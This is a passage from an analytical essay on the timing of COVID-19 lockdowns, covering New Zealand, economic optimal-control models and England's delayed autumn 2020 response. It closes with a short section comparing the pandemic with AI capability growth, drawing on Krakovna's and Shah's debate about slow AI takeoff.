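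Luck also played a part. New Zealand found its first case five weeks after South Korea, when it could already see what was happening in Italy. But it was not lucky in how often the virus arrived, since Jemma Geoghegan and colleagues used genomes to identify 277 separate introductions in the first wave. Only about a fifth of these led to more than one further case. Many chains of transmission ended early, as in Hellewell and colleagues' simulations. Chance helps most while there are few chains, so a country that acts early also has more opportunity to benefit from it.

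### The later costs of elimination

An elimination strategy has to succeed every time the virus enters the country. In August 2021 New Zealand locked down again after finding a single case of Delta, a much more transmissible variant. This time Auckland's lockdown lasted 107 days and did not eliminate the virus there. A variant with a higher R leaves contact tracers less room for error and requires stricter distancing to stay below the tipping point, so a strategy that worked in 2020 could fail in 2021 with the same staff.

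New Zealand's Royal Commission on COVID-19 Lessons Learned found in its first report that the country had no "plan B" beyond elimination, according to The Spinoff's *Covid-19 Royal Commission releases first report* (2024). It also found that the government had made poor use of the quiet period between June 2020 and August 2021. The commission's second report, *Whītiki Aotearoa* (2026), concludes that officials adapted too slowly to later variants and that some people lost all faith in government. RNZ's *Covid-19 response inquiry finds government's response effective but late, poorly communicated* (2026) reported that the move away from elimination was "far from smooth" and that Auckland's lockdown went on longer than necessary. Chris Hipkins, who had been the minister responsible, told reporters, "We lost the room in Auckland," according to the Shepparton News.

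There were economic costs too. Beehive's *COVID-19 Inquiry released* (2026), a statement by the present government, blames pandemic spending for higher house prices and living costs, and says the debt left less room to respond to future shocks. The present government's ministers were political opponents of the government that did the spending. Countries that did not pursue elimination also borrowed heavily, so the strategy can't account for all of these costs.

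The NZ Royal Commission COVID-19 Lessons Learned found that elimination saved many lives and that New Zealand spent less time in lockdown than many other countries. PHCC, a public health research centre whose director had advocated elimination, notes that New Zealand had little or no excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. The virus has since caused or contributed to about 5,500 deaths, most of them after the country reopened. By then over 90% of people aged 12 and over were fully vaccinated, so most New Zealanders caught the virus when it was much less likely to kill them. The later mistakes were mainly about when to lift restrictions, and New Zealand could have lifted them sooner in 2021 without having delayed its initial response in March 2020.

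## When a planner would act: economic models of lockdown timing

Restrictions do harm from the first day, so the earliest possible date is not necessarily the best one. In spring 2020 economists began to work out the best date by modeling a planner who understands the epidemic, can impose any level of restrictions on any day, and wants to minimize the combined cost of deaths and lost output. In most of these models the planner acts at once or within weeks. In a few, the planner waits until much of the population has caught the virus, because the assumptions about vaccines, hospitals and what a lockdown can achieve differ.

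### The planner's problem

Alvarez, Argente and Lippi (2020), in *A Simple Planning Problem for COVID-19 Lockdown*, wrote one of the simplest versions. It uses the standard SIR model, in which S, I and Z are the shares of the population that are susceptible, infected and recovered (Z because R already stands for the reproduction number). Each day the planner chooses L, the share of susceptible and infected people in lockdown. The groups then change at these rates:

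dS/dt = −β(1 − θL)²SI

dI/dt = β(1 − θL)²SI − γI

dZ/dt = (γ − φ)I

Here β is the rate at which one infected person infects others when everyone is susceptible and nobody is in lockdown. θ, between 0 and 1, measures how well a lockdown prevents contact. γ is the rate at which infections end, through recovery or death, and φ is the rate at which infected people die. φ rises with I, because overloaded hospitals treat patients less well. The lockdown term is squared because a lockdown keeps both susceptible and infected people at home. If it removes half of each group from circulation, only a quarter of the risky meetings still happen.

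The planner chooses L over time to minimise the total cost:

∫ e^(−(r + ν)t) × [wL(S + I) + VφI] dt

In the brackets, wL(S + I) is the output lost to lockdown, where w is one person's output. The term VφI is the cost of the deaths, where V is the value placed on a life. The integral adds up these costs from the start of the plan. Later costs count for less, partly because the planner discounts the future at rate r, and partly because a vaccine and cure, which arrive at rate ν, may have ended the epidemic by then. No exact formula solves the problem, so economists solve it by computer.

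### Four planners

Alvarez and colleagues start their model when 1% of people are infected. Their planner waits two more weeks before starting a lockdown, which covers 60% of the population after a month and costs 8% of a year's GDP. The planner lifts the last restrictions after about four months. In the published version, *A Simple Planning Problem for COVID-19 Lock-down, Testing, and Tracing* (2021), the lockdown covers almost 50% of the population after a month.

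They set V at 20 times annual GDP per person, or $1.3 million, but American estimates are usually closer to $10 million. With V at 140 times GDP per person, the planner starts almost immediately and keeps the strictest lockdown for about ten months. But if the fatality rate stays at 1% however full the hospitals are, the best policy at the lower value is practically no lockdown.

The weakness of the modelled lockdown explains that odd result. With the model's main parameters, R is 3.6 without restrictions. A lockdown can cover at most 70% of people, and θ is 0.5, so it blocks at most 58% of transmission and leaves R at 1.5 or higher. Suppression is impossible until about a third of the population is immune. Before then the planner can only slow the epidemic, mainly to protect hospitals. Alvarez and colleagues acknowledge that they had no hard evidence for their value of θ. Ferguson estimated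 that R fell to 0.6 or 0.7 in England's first lockdown.

The two-week wait also ends later in the epidemic than it sounds. By then, about 6% of the population is infected and 9% has caught the virus at some point. That 9% is near the top of the range Rice and colleagues gave for Britain's entire first wave.

*The Macroeconomics of Epidemics* (Eichenbaum, Rebelo and Trabandt, 2020) models people who can protect themselves by shopping and working less. A planner discourages contact by taxing consumption, which represents closures and other restrictions. If no vaccine is possible, the tax starts at 4.5% and rises gradually to 72% in week 37. In that case, holding infections down from the start would only postpone them, as SAGE also reasoned before 13 March.

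The possibility of a vaccine reverses this. If one has a 1 in 52 chance of arriving each week, the planner imposes severe restrictions immediately. In the fullest version, which also includes possible treatments and limited hospital capacity, the tax starts at 43% and reaches 76% in week 32. Consumption falls by 22% in the first year, compared with 7% if people only protect themselves. Deaths fall from 0.40% of the population to 0.26%, even if no vaccine or treatment ever arrives. A planner who starts only in week 33 has to impose much harsher restrictions, and many more people still die.

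This model understates the effect of a single week's delay, though. Eichenbaum and colleagues set R at 1.45 and the average infection at 18 days, so infections take about a month to double. Waiting a week makes the outbreak 17% larger in the model, whereas the same wait in March 2020 made outbreaks several times larger.

Jarosch, Farboodi and Shimer (2020), in *Internal and External Effects of Social Distancing in a Pandemic*, modelled an epidemic that initially grows by 30% a day. People in their model protect themselves only once the risk becomes noticeable, and ignore the risk they pose to others. Their planner therefore reduces social activity as soon as the disease appears, when one person in a million is infected, and keeps it down for years if nobody finds a cure. The restrictions are never very strict. They keep R slightly above 1 while most people are susceptible, because a lower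 R would mostly postpone infections. If the virus is already widespread when the policy starts, the planner may push R below 1 for a while.

Starting at one infection per million people instead of 1% means starting about 13 doublings sooner, or 53 days if infections double every 4 days. The value placed on a life explains little of this difference. Jarosch and colleagues value a life at $10 million but assume that only 0.2% of infected people die, so the expected cost of deaths is $20,000 per infection, compared with at least $13,000 for Alvarez and colleagues. The cost of mild restrictions probably matters more. In the Jarosch model, cutting activity by 20% blocks 36% of transmission at little cost, while the 43% cut needed to bring R down to 1 costs nearly six times as much. In the Alvarez model, sending the first person home costs as much as sending the last, so the planner has no cheap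 way to begin.

*Optimal Targeted Lockdowns in a Multigroup SIR Model* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2021) divides adults into three age groups and assumes a vaccine will arrive after 18 months. If everyone faces the same rules, keeping deaths below 0.1% of adults requires a full or partial lockdown for almost the whole 18 months, so it has to begin near the start. This costs 25.9% of a year's GDP. Stricter rules for people over 65 reduce the cost to 17.6%. A planner who refuses to lose more than 10% of GDP chooses a shorter lockdown and lets the population reach herd immunity. Deaths are then 0.72% of adults with uniform rules, or 0.27% with stricter rules for people over 65.

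A modest difference in the value placed on a life can change which strategy the planner chooses. With uniform rules, the planner waits for the vaccine if a young adult's life is valued at $3.8 million, but accepts herd immunity if it is valued at $2.8 million.

| Model | When restrictions start | How strict they are | How long they last | What drives the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alvarez and colleagues | Two weeks after 1% are infected | 60% of people in lockdown | About 4 months | Weak lockdown, hospital overload, value of life |
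| Eichenbaum and colleagues, fullest version | Immediately | Consumption tax of 43%, rising to 76% | More than 44 weeks | Chance of a vaccine |
| Jarosch and colleagues | As soon as the disease appears | R slightly above 1 | Years, if no cure arrives | Self-protection that comes too late, cheap mild measures |
| Acemoglu and colleagues, low-death plan | Near the start | Strictest for over-65s | Until about the vaccine's arrival | Age differences in fatality, date of the vaccine |

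Other models also tend to favour an early start. In Jones, Philippon and Venkateswaran (2020), *Optimal Mitigation Policies in a Pandemic*, the planner begins with drastic measures when 0.1% of people are infected. Deaths fall from 1.75% of the people initially susceptible, with private precautions alone, to 0.15%, while consumption initially drops by about 25%. Fu, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Lockdown Policy for Covid-19*, also recommend starting as early as possible, but found it more important not to end the lockdown too soon. The models agree much less about duration. Gonzalez-Eiras and Niepelt (2020), in *On the Optimal 'Lockdown' during an Epidemic*, calculated that the United States should cut economic activity by two-thirds for only about 50 days.

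### Letting infections grow and forcing them back down

A government that delays restrictions avoids their cost in the meantime. Hondou (2020), in *Economic irreversibility in pandemic control processes*, proved that under certain conditions the delay later costs more than it saved. The proof compares two policies that end with as many infections as they started with. One holds infections level by keeping R at 1, while the other lets them grow for a while and then forces them back down.

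Let C(R) be the daily cost of the restrictions that produce a given R. Hondou assumes that C is convex, meaning that each further cut in R costs at least as much as the last. (His discussion calls the curve concave, but his proof assumes convexity.) Convexity is plausible because a government can start with cheap measures such as handwashing and masks before it closes businesses.

Suppose R is 1 + a for t₁ days and then 1 − b for t₂ days. Infections return to their original level when a × t₁ = b × t₂, so R averages 1 over the whole period. If the cost is a convex function of R, alternating between the two values can't have a lower average cost than holding R at 1.

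For example, suppose R is 2 without restrictions, infections last 5 days on average, and C(R) = (2 − R)²:

1. Holding R at 1 for 35 days costs 1 unit a day, or 35 in total.
2. Doing nothing for the first 7 days costs nothing, but infections grow fourfold.
3. Restrictions that lower R to 0.75 then take 28 days to bring infections back down. They cost 1.56 units a day, or about 44 in total.

The delay makes the restrictions 25% more expensive, and the average number of infections over the 35 days is more than twice as high. If C were a straight line, the restrictions would cost the same either way, and the delay would be worse only because of the extra infections. Large fixed costs could favour the delay, because if a strict lockdown cost hardly more per day than a loose one, 28 strict days would be cheaper than 35 loose ones, though more people would fall ill.

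The proof covers only the phase of exponential growth and leaves out vaccines. It also doesn't apply to a government that is aiming for herd immunity and so never intends to bring infections back down. It doesn't determine the level at which to hold infections, but a low level is better than a high one because C does not depend on how many people are infected. Contact tracing is another reason to prefer a low level, since it can replace some restrictions while cases are few.

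### When starting sooner backfires

Starting a lockdown early can do harm if a country can sustain only a short one and no vaccine is coming. In *Optimal intervention strategies for minimizing total incidence during an epidemic*, Britton and Leskelä (2022) fixed the total amount of restriction a planner could impose. They proved that the fewest people ever catch the virus under a single lockdown at maximum strength, started at one particular time.

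In the paper's main example, R is 3 and a lockdown blocks 75% of transmission. Without a lockdown, 94.0% of people eventually catch the virus. A 20-day lockdown works best if it starts on day 23.6, which reduces the total to 75.8%. If the lockdown starts seven days earlier but ends on the same date, 90.7% catch the virus. This 27-day lockdown leads to 19.7% more infections than the 20-day one because it leaves so many people susceptible that a large second wave follows.

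This is a serious objection to the idea that earlier is always better, and it is close to what worried Whitty in February 2020. But under the "best" plan, about 57% of people have already caught the virus when the lockdown starts, and 29% are infected at that moment. In a country of 67 million where 1% of infections are fatal, about 510,000 people would still die, compared with about 610,000 under the earlier start. Even the lower figure assumes that hospitals could treat 19 million simultaneous infections without the fatality rate rising.

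Britton and Leskelä note that the best policy could be quite different if a vaccine were on the way or the country were willing to keep restrictions for much longer, and that their model cannot represent elimination. The best policy also depends on the planner's aim. With the same budget, a planner who wants the lowest peak starts on day 17 and uses milder restrictions for 36.6 days. At most 7.5% of people are then infected at once, but 84.3% eventually catch the virus.

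Morris and colleagues, whose work Britton and Leskelä summarise, studied how best to lower the peak of infections with an intervention of limited length. The best plan is to wait, hold infections level for a time, suppress them as completely as possible, and then lift all restrictions. They warned that such plans depend on precise timing. In Britton and Leskelä's example, a planner who meant to hold infections at 7.5% but started two days late would have to hold them at about 14%. Governments could not time an intervention that precisely because they did not know to within a week how far their epidemics had advanced.

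### Waiting for information

These planners know how dangerous the virus is and how quickly it spreads, so they learn nothing by waiting, though a real government might. Economists use the term "option value" for the benefit of postponing a costly decision until more is known. To judge whether waiting is worthwhile, a government has to compare this benefit with the harm from the epidemic's growth in the meantime.

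Suppose officials will know in a week whether an outbreak is a serious threat. If they impose restrictions now and the alarm is false, they waste 7 days of restrictions. If they wait and the threat is real, the lockdown has to last 34 days longer, according to Arnold and colleagues' model of England. If p is the probability that the threat is real, restricting now leads to fewer days of restrictions on average when 34p is greater than 7(1 − p), or when p is above 17%. Counting deaths as well lowers this threshold.

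Waiting is therefore the right response to most alarms. A government that locked down every time there was a 5% chance of a pandemic would do more harm than good and lose the public's trust. But slow information is not a reason to wait longer. If the answer took three weeks instead of one, infections doubling every 4 days would grow 38-fold instead of 3.4-fold. Wider testing is usually better, because it brings the answer sooner and does little harm if the alarm is false.

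The two mistakes also differ in how easily a government can correct them. It can't undo infections, but it can lift an unnecessary lockdown within days, although bankruptcies and lost schooling may have lasting effects. A country that suppresses the virus early can switch to mitigation later, while one that starts with mitigation needs a much longer lockdown to return to low case numbers.

The balance of costs and benefits changes during a lockdown too. Johnson points out that the benefits are likely to shrink exponentially as infections fall, while the costs add up steadily. He estimates that under the value-for-money rules for British medical treatments, it would be reasonable to spend about £9 billion to prevent the roughly 30,000 extra deaths in his example from early 2021. The government's furlough scheme alone, which paid the wages of people who couldn't work, cost an average of £3.7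 billion a month. Johnson tentatively concludes that the first two months of that lockdown may have been worth the cost, but the case for continuing was less clear.

At the start of an epidemic, by contrast, a lockdown can achieve a lot even while infections are few, because each infection prevented during exponential growth also prevents all the later infections it would have caused. Johnson's point also makes delay look worse. In his example, deaths halved about every 15 days. If a late start makes the outbreak four times larger, the benefits of lockdown take two more halvings, or 30 days, to shrink to the point where continuing is no longer worthwhile.

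Costs may also rise faster than Johnson assumes. Rogers (2020), in *Ending the COVID-19 epidemic in the United Kingdom*, assumes that a lockdown's cost is proportional to the square of its length, reasoning that a short closure does little damage but a long one ruins businesses and leads to redundancies. On that assumption, the 69-day lockdown in Arnold and colleagues' model would cost nearly four times as much as the 35-day one.

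### Which conditions held in March 2020

Two of the conditions for waiting held: a first lockdown would leave most people susceptible, and no vaccine was close. But the planner in Eichenbaum and colleagues' model acts at once when a vaccine takes a year on average to arrive, and the planner in Jarosch and colleagues' model does so when a cure is expected to take a year and a half. So a long expected wait for a vaccine did not by itself rule out acting early.

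The other conditions for waiting mostly did not hold. Hospitals could not cope with a mitigated epidemic, lockdowns could bring R well below 1, and people in Britain tolerated a lockdown for much longer than 20 days. Timing a late lockdown also required knowing how far the epidemic had advanced, which SAGE had underestimated.

In early March, governments could not be sure that a lockdown would work or that people would comply for long. That uncertainty was a reason to start with cheaper restrictions, but not a reason to let infections keep growing. By then the chance of a serious epidemic was far above 17%, since Ferguson had been almost certain by late February that the virus was spreading within the UK.

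## England's autumn of 2020: the same delay with better data

In March 2020 the British government did not know how many people had the virus, and ministers have blamed much of that month's delay on this. By September they had good estimates of how many infections there were and how fast they were growing. On 21 September SAGE included a short lockdown in a list of options, but England did not lock down until 5 November, 45 days later, and then for longer. The second wave therefore helps to show how much of the spring delay came from a lack of data.

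### What the government knew by September

The biggest improvement was that the Office for National Statistics (ONS) and Imperial College's REACT-1 study now swabbed random samples of the population, so they could count infections in people who had no symptoms or never sought a test. Laboratories were doing about 228,000 tests a day by mid-July, up from fewer than 2,000 in early March. Antibody surveys had narrowed the estimates of the fatality rate, and hospital records showed how long patients took to become seriously ill. Ferguson considers the resulting system perhaps the most comprehensive in the world.

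The government also had months of warning. In early May, Ferguson's team told SAGE that every plan for leaving the first lockdown would lead to a large autumn wave unless people kept their distance or new restrictions followed. In July the Academy of Medical Sciences warned that a bad winter could bring almost 120,000 hospital deaths. According to the *Written Statement of Boris Johnson* (2023), Whitty told ministers on 16 July that the two main dangers were the winter and the return of schools in September.

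The virus was rare in England by mid-July, when an estimated 14,000 people were infected, down from 149,000 in early May. England reopened its pubs and restaurants on 4 July, although advisers had called the reopening package high-risk, and in August the Treasury paid half the cost of many restaurant meals. Boris Johnson says he and the chancellor, Rishi Sunak, discussed this scheme with Whitty and Vallance. According to BBC News, the Inquiry found that it was "devised in the absence of any scientific advice".

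Some lags remained even with better data. Ferguson and other modellers noticed on 25 July that cases were rising in all age groups, but SAGE's modelling group could not say with 95% certainty that R was above 1 until 10 September. The group combined cases, admissions and deaths, which respond to new infections at different speeds, and needed at least two weeks of increases in any of them.

Contact tracing had improved much less than testing. Modellers thought tracers needed to reach 10 to 30 contacts per case to cut R by 40% or more. Tracers rarely averaged more than three, and 90% of those contacts lived with the infected person and already had to isolate. A later official analysis estimated that the whole system reduced transmission by only about 5% more than the existing isolation rules did.

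### From the rule of six to the second lockdown

The table gives the ONS's first published estimates of how many people in private households had the virus. Officials saw each one about a week after the survey period ended. The doubling times come from comparing each estimate with the one before.

| Decision | Survey week | Infected people in England | Doubling time since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
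| Rule of six announced, 9 September | 4–10 September | 60,000 (1 in 900) | |
| SAGE's advice, 21 September | 13–19 September | 104,000 (1 in 500) | 11 days |
| Tiers begin, 14 October | 10–16 October | 433,000 (1 in 130) | 13 days |
| Second lockdown begins, 5 November | 31 October–6 November | 654,000 (1 in 85) | 35 days |
| Second lockdown ends, 2 December | 29 November–5 December | 482,000 (1 in 115) | falling |
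| Christmas plans cut back, 19 December | 12–18 December | 646,000 (1 in 85) | 31 days |
| Third lockdown announced, 4 January | 27 December–2 January | 1,122,000 (1 in 50) | 19 days |

The rule of six limited most social gatherings to six people. SAGE had warned that it was unlikely to be effective, according to the Inquiry's account, reposted in Owl's *Covid Inquiry* (2025). On 17 September, SAGE estimated R at 1.1 to 1.4 and said no single measure was likely to bring it below 1 (*SAGE 57 minutes*, 2020).

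On the same day, Johnson's closest advisers were discussing a two-week circuit breaker, and messages quoted in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Transcript of Module 2 Public Hearing on 07 December 2023* (2023) show that Cummings wanted to consider one. Vallance wrote that the lesson was to "go fast, go a bit harder than you think you need". Three days later Johnson heard from scientists with opposing views, including the lockdown sceptics Sunetra Gupta and Carl Heneghan and Sweden's state epidemiologist, Anders Tegnell. John Edmunds showed him that waiting would lead to far more cases. Johnson respected Edmunds but considered him gloomy, and recalls wanting to "give the Rule of 6 a chance to work". He thought the sceptics largely agreed with SAGE when pressed. Gupta emailed the next day to say she had not had a proper chance to respond.

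The *SAGE 58 minutes* (2020), from 21 September, estimated that infections could be doubling as often as every 7 days. SAGE shortlisted five measures:

- a circuit breaker
- working from home for everyone who could
- a ban on visits between households
- closure of pubs, restaurants, gyms and hairdressers
- online teaching at universities and colleges

SAGE was highly confident that faster and stricter action would mean fewer deaths, though it called the evidence on individual measures weak. A paper for the meeting warned that inaction would lead to "a very large epidemic with catastrophic consequences", as HuffPost's *Six Times The Government Could Have Done More* reported. On 22 September Johnson chose working from home, a 10 pm closing time for pubs and wider use of masks. Ferguson thought these measures would at best slow the growth.

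It probably did slow the spread somewhat. REACT-1 had found infections doubling every 7.7 days in late August and early September, faster than in any later row of the table. But the number of infected people still rose about sixfold from the week before SAGE's advice to the week the lockdown began. Arnold and colleagues estimate that cases grew 3.8-fold over the disputed week in March. The virus spread more slowly in autumn, but the government waited more than six times as long.

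Knock and colleagues estimated that R was about 0.88 during the second lockdown. At that value, the number of infected people would have taken about ten weeks to return to its mid-September level. The lockdown lasted four weeks, and the number fell by about a quarter.

### What a circuit breaker would have achieved

In its paper of 21 September, SAGE estimated that two weeks of restrictions as strict and well observed as those of late May could delay the epidemic by about 28 days or more. Suppose infections normally double every D days, but halve every H days during L days of restrictions. The restrictions produce L/H halvings, which take L × D/H days of renewed growth to undo. Adding the L days of restrictions gives a total delay of L × (1 + D/H). If infections fall as quickly as they had been rising, 14 days of restrictions delay the epidemic by 28 days.

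Ferguson's team told SAGE's modellers on 15 October that a two-week break as effective as the first lockdown would delay the epidemic by up to 26 days. If the break cut transmission by only half as much, the delay would be 10 days. A delay shorter than the 14-day break means infections would have kept rising during it, but more slowly. The benefit therefore depended heavily on compliance.

Infections doubled every 13 days from mid-September to mid-October. At that rate, setting the epidemic back by 28 days would make it 78% smaller on any later date while that growth continued, and setting it back by 10 days would make it 41% smaller. Matt Keeling and colleagues at the University of Warwick modelled a two-week break in late October. In one scenario, it reduced deaths up to the end of the year from 19,900 to 12,100 and roughly halved hospital admissions.

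A circuit breaker postpones infections, and whether it also prevents them depends on what follows. Nicholas Davies and colleagues at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine found that an earlier autumn lockdown would have reduced deaths in the short term but led to a faster resurgence after January. By then, however, the oldest people were getting vaccinated. The Inquiry concluded that a circuit breaker in late September or early October could have made the November lockdown shorter or conceivably unnecessary (UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*). That caution is justified because the Imperial estimate ranges from a useful pause to a gain of ten days.

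### What the tiers did to R

From 14 October the government assigned each area of England to one of three tiers. Tier 2 banned households from mixing indoors. Tier 3 added closures, including pubs that did not serve meals and, in some places, gyms. Two research teams estimated the effects:

| Restrictions | Imperial: cut in R | London School: cut in R (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 2 | under 7% (Tiers 1 and 2) | 2% (0 to 4%) |
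| Tier 3 | 23% | 10% (6 to 14%) |

The Imperial team compared estimates of R in each local area with what R would have been without the tiers, while Davies and colleagues worked from changes in people's movements and contacts. The difference between their estimates matters because R was not far above 1. If R was 1.25, a 23% cut would bring it to 0.96 and infections would slowly fall, but a 10% cut would leave it at 1.13 and infections would keep growing. By the Imperial estimate, putting the whole country in Tier 3 by the end of October would have brought R below 1 in 93% of local areas. By Davies and colleagues' estimate, it would not have brought R below 1 in many of them.

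Either way, the government used Tier 3 too late to test it properly. Ferguson objected that ministers reserved it for places where infections and hospital demand were already highest, so other areas would reach the same levels before they got effective restrictions. Negotiations could delay it further, as in Greater Manchester, which entered Tier 3 on 23 October after ministers and local leaders had argued for ten days, largely about money.

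By 28 October SAGE's modellers were projecting that hospital admissions would pass April's level by mid-November, and on 31 October Johnson announced the lockdown. The government's slides that day also included scenarios that modellers had produced more than two weeks earlier, before the tiers existed. Ferguson was uncomfortable with their inclusion and thought the newer projections should have been enough.

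The ONS estimates suggest that growth had already slowed a great deal by then, and Wood and colleagues' reconstruction also puts the peak before the lockdown. Johnson told the Inquiry that his combination of national and regional measures had a very good chance of working, because infections were turning down by 22 November. But England had been in lockdown for 17 days by that date. One person in 85 was infected, so even if infections had levelled off there without the lockdown, hundreds of people would have died each day.

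### Alpha and Christmas

A more transmissible variant, later named Alpha, had been spreading in Kent since at least September. Davies and colleagues later estimated that its R was 43 to 90% higher than that of earlier variants. If the November restrictions held R at 0.88 for those earlier variants, Alpha's R would have been about 1.3 to 1.7. Alpha infections would then have doubled every one to two weeks while total infections fell during the lockdown.

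Ministers could not have known this in November. Researchers first noticed on 7 December that the variant was growing unusually fast, and within two days they had linked it to areas where cases were rising quickly. But cases in London, the South East and the East of England had accelerated as soon as the lockdown ended on 2 December, and the government could have responded to that without knowing the cause.

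On 24 November the four UK governments agreed to let three households meet over Christmas. Hancock told Parliament about the variant on 14 December and said cases in parts of the south-east were doubling about every seven days. On 16 December Johnson still said it would be "frankly inhuman" to cancel Christmas. Three days later he put London and much of the south-east under new Tier 4 restrictions, which were close to a lockdown, and limited mixing elsewhere in England to Christmas Day.

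SAGE advised on 22 December that restrictions like November's were highly unlikely to keep R below 1 against Alpha. The third lockdown, which closed schools, came 13 days later, after many primary schools had reopened for a single day. Pagel notes that English hospitals admitted more than twice as many COVID-19 patients in the second wave as in the first. The UK recorded 85,000 deaths between September and March. Ferguson believes a large majority of these were avoidable at no greater economic cost. This is his judgement rather than a model result, and Alpha makes the number of avoidable deaths especially hard to estimate.

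### Wales, Northern Ireland, Scotland and the Czech Republic

The Welsh government did order a circuit breaker, which it called a firebreak, but it also acted late. Advisers said on 5 October that Wales needed more restrictions. Ministers did not ask for a firebreak to be modelled until 11 October, and it did not begin until 23 October. The Technical Advisory Cell's *Fire Break* (2020), a cabinet paper of 18 October, warned that Wales had already breached several of the triggers for action agreed in the summer. Nation.Cymru reported that Mark Drakeford, then first minister, and other witnesses told the Inquiry that funding from the UK government had affected the firebreak's timing and length. The Welsh government could close businesses, but it relied on the Treasury to support their workers.

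The firebreak lasted 17 days. Infections fell, then rose again within weeks, and Wales was back in lockdown on 20 December. The firebreak had started late, and Welsh ministers relaxed restrictions faster than their scientists advised. Johnson cites the rebound as evidence that circuit breakers might not work, but it is better evidence about those that start late and end quickly. From August to December, Wales had the highest age-adjusted death rate of the four UK nations.

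In Northern Ireland, advisers wanted six weeks of restrictions and ministers chose four, starting on 16 October. In November, the parties sharing power disagreed about an extension. Naomi Long, the justice minister, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) that all the circuit-breaker restrictions would have ended that week without a decision. Ministers extended the restrictions for a week, let them lapse for a week and then reintroduced them for two. Hallett links the lapse to a 25% rise in cases. If cases kept rising by 25% a week, they would double about every three weeks. Some of the people counted in that rise may have caught the virus before the lapse began, because testing lags infection.

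Scotland avoided a national lockdown that autumn, and its cases grew more gradually. The Inquiry credits swift, strict local measures. But Scotland also banned most visits to other people's homes nationwide from 23 September, two days after SAGE had shortlisted that measure, and closed pubs across its central belt in October. Its success is therefore clearer evidence for early action than for a purely local approach. These measures did not protect Scotland from Alpha, and the mainland went into lockdown on 5 January.

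The Czech government went from one of the fastest in Europe to respond to one of the slowest within six months. It declared a state of emergency on 12 March, before the country had recorded a death, and made masks compulsory in public a week later. By the end of June about 33 people per million had died of COVID-19, compared with about 600 in the UK. In August the health ministry announced that masks would return in most indoor places from 1 September, but Andrej Babiš's government dropped much of the plan within days, with regional elections due in early October.

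Reported cases in Czechia rose from about 500 a day at the start of September to 15,000 in late October. Babiš admitted on 21 September that he had relaxed too much over the summer, but the government did not declare a new emergency until 30 September, effective 5 October, and closed most shops only on 22 October. By the end of the year, Czech deaths had reached about 1,100 per million, about the same as in the UK. Babiš had also been prime minister in the spring, and he knew far more about the virus by autumn. The good result in spring may have made the autumn warnings less convincing.

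### Which explanations survive

Hallett calls the UK's repetition of its earlier failings "inexcusable", because governments had better data, more testing and ample warning. Ignorance explains little of the delay in September and October. Johnson told the Inquiry that the mistake in spring had been to misjudge where the UK was on the curve, and that by autumn "we were in much less doubt about that". He also appears to have understood exponential growth, since he told colleagues on 21 September that the spring had shown the consequences of deciding too late. Pagel quotes Edmunds as saying that the failure did not come from "a lack of situational awareness".

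Johnson also thought it unfair to close restaurants in Devon and Cornwall because of infections in the West Midlands. He says that Hancock opposed a circuit breaker too, and that Whitty still considered a regional approach justified on 20 October. These were reasonable arguments for different rules in different places, but not for weak rules where infections were growing. SAGE had advised against targeting areas too narrowly.

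Johnson also feared that one short lockdown would lead to another, and that the poorest people would suffer most. The models support part of this, because a circuit breaker only delays the spread. But England waited and still had repeated lockdowns, one in November and another from January, when non-essential shops closed for 14 weeks. The autumn delay was not responsible for all of that, since Alpha would probably have forced some winter restrictions anyway. Still, Ferguson seems right that the government judged the harm from restrictions over too short a period and overlooked that acting earlier also lets it lift them earlier.

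The lack of a vaccine was another of Johnson's reasons, since he could not say when a cycle of lockdowns would end. Whitty had told him in July that planning for a vaccine by Christmas would be unrealistic. But several vaccines were in late trials by September, and the chance that one would succeed made it more valuable to postpone infections. Pfizer announced that its vaccine worked before ministers settled the Christmas rules on 24 November, so the prospect of vaccination was a reason for more caution at Christmas. The first patients received the vaccine on 8 December.

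The way the government made decisions also explains much of the delay. It tended to wait and see whether each measure worked before trying a stronger one, as Johnson did with the rule of six and then the tiers. In addition, the alert system of May 2020 initially provided for tighter restrictions only if there was a "material risk of healthcare services being overwhelmed". Ferguson had worried from the start that the system's focus on the number of cases, instead of their growth, would delay action until infections were very high. Under such a rule, ministers would wait even if they had more accurate data.

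Better data might still have made a difference in March. Infections were doubling every three to four days, and a government that had seen this clearly might have acted sooner because hospitals had only weeks left. Slower growth in autumn may have made waiting more tempting. The number of infected people rose by an average of about 30% a week from mid-September to early November, which could seem manageable each time ministers decided to wait.

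## AI capability growth: does the comparison with February 2020 hold?

One of the fastest-growing measures of AI progress in late 2026 rises by about 5% a week, far more slowly than infections rose even in England's autumn wave. Some writers fear that governments will hesitate over AI as they did over the virus, and that the delay will do the same kind of harm. Others think the comparison fails because a more capable AI system, unlike an infection, is not harmful in itself.

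### Krakovna and Shah on wasted warnings

The AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna made an early version of the comparison in *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020). "Slow takeoff" means a gradual transition to advanced AI. Krakovna used a definition by Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

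A slow AI takeoff might be safer than a fast one because institutions could learn from weaker systems, act on warning signs and agree in time that there was a problem. Krakovna argued that the pandemic had offered these chances and that most governments had wasted them. They had the experience of SARS but didn't adapt its lessons to a virus that people could spread without symptoms. Western countries had at least a month to stock up on protective equipment and build testing capacity. As late as March 2020 many people still dismissed the virus as no worse than flu, so anyone who acted in time risked looking hysterical. Krakovna called the argument fairly speculative, but doubted that a slow takeoff would be much safer unless institutions improved.

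Rohin Shah, who works on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), replied that the two problems differ in important ways. He expected the underlying causes of misalignment to stay much the same as systems grow more powerful, so lessons from weak systems would apply to stronger ones. He thought the pandemic, by contrast, had brought many new problems. Other commenters objected that governments had also failed at problems they already understood, and Shah conceded that this weakened his point.

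Shah's argument about time is harder to dismiss. Most institutions took about two months to act, from mid-January to mid-March 2020. That was too slow for the virus, but he expected decision-makers to have several years for AI. He also pointed out that people working on alignment hope to prevent dangerous systems from being deployed, so the fair comparison would be with what governments did about pandemics before 2020, judged by what they knew at the time. Krakovna answered that a shortage of protective equipment was easy to predict, and that governments can make pandemics less likely, for example through stricter laboratory safety.

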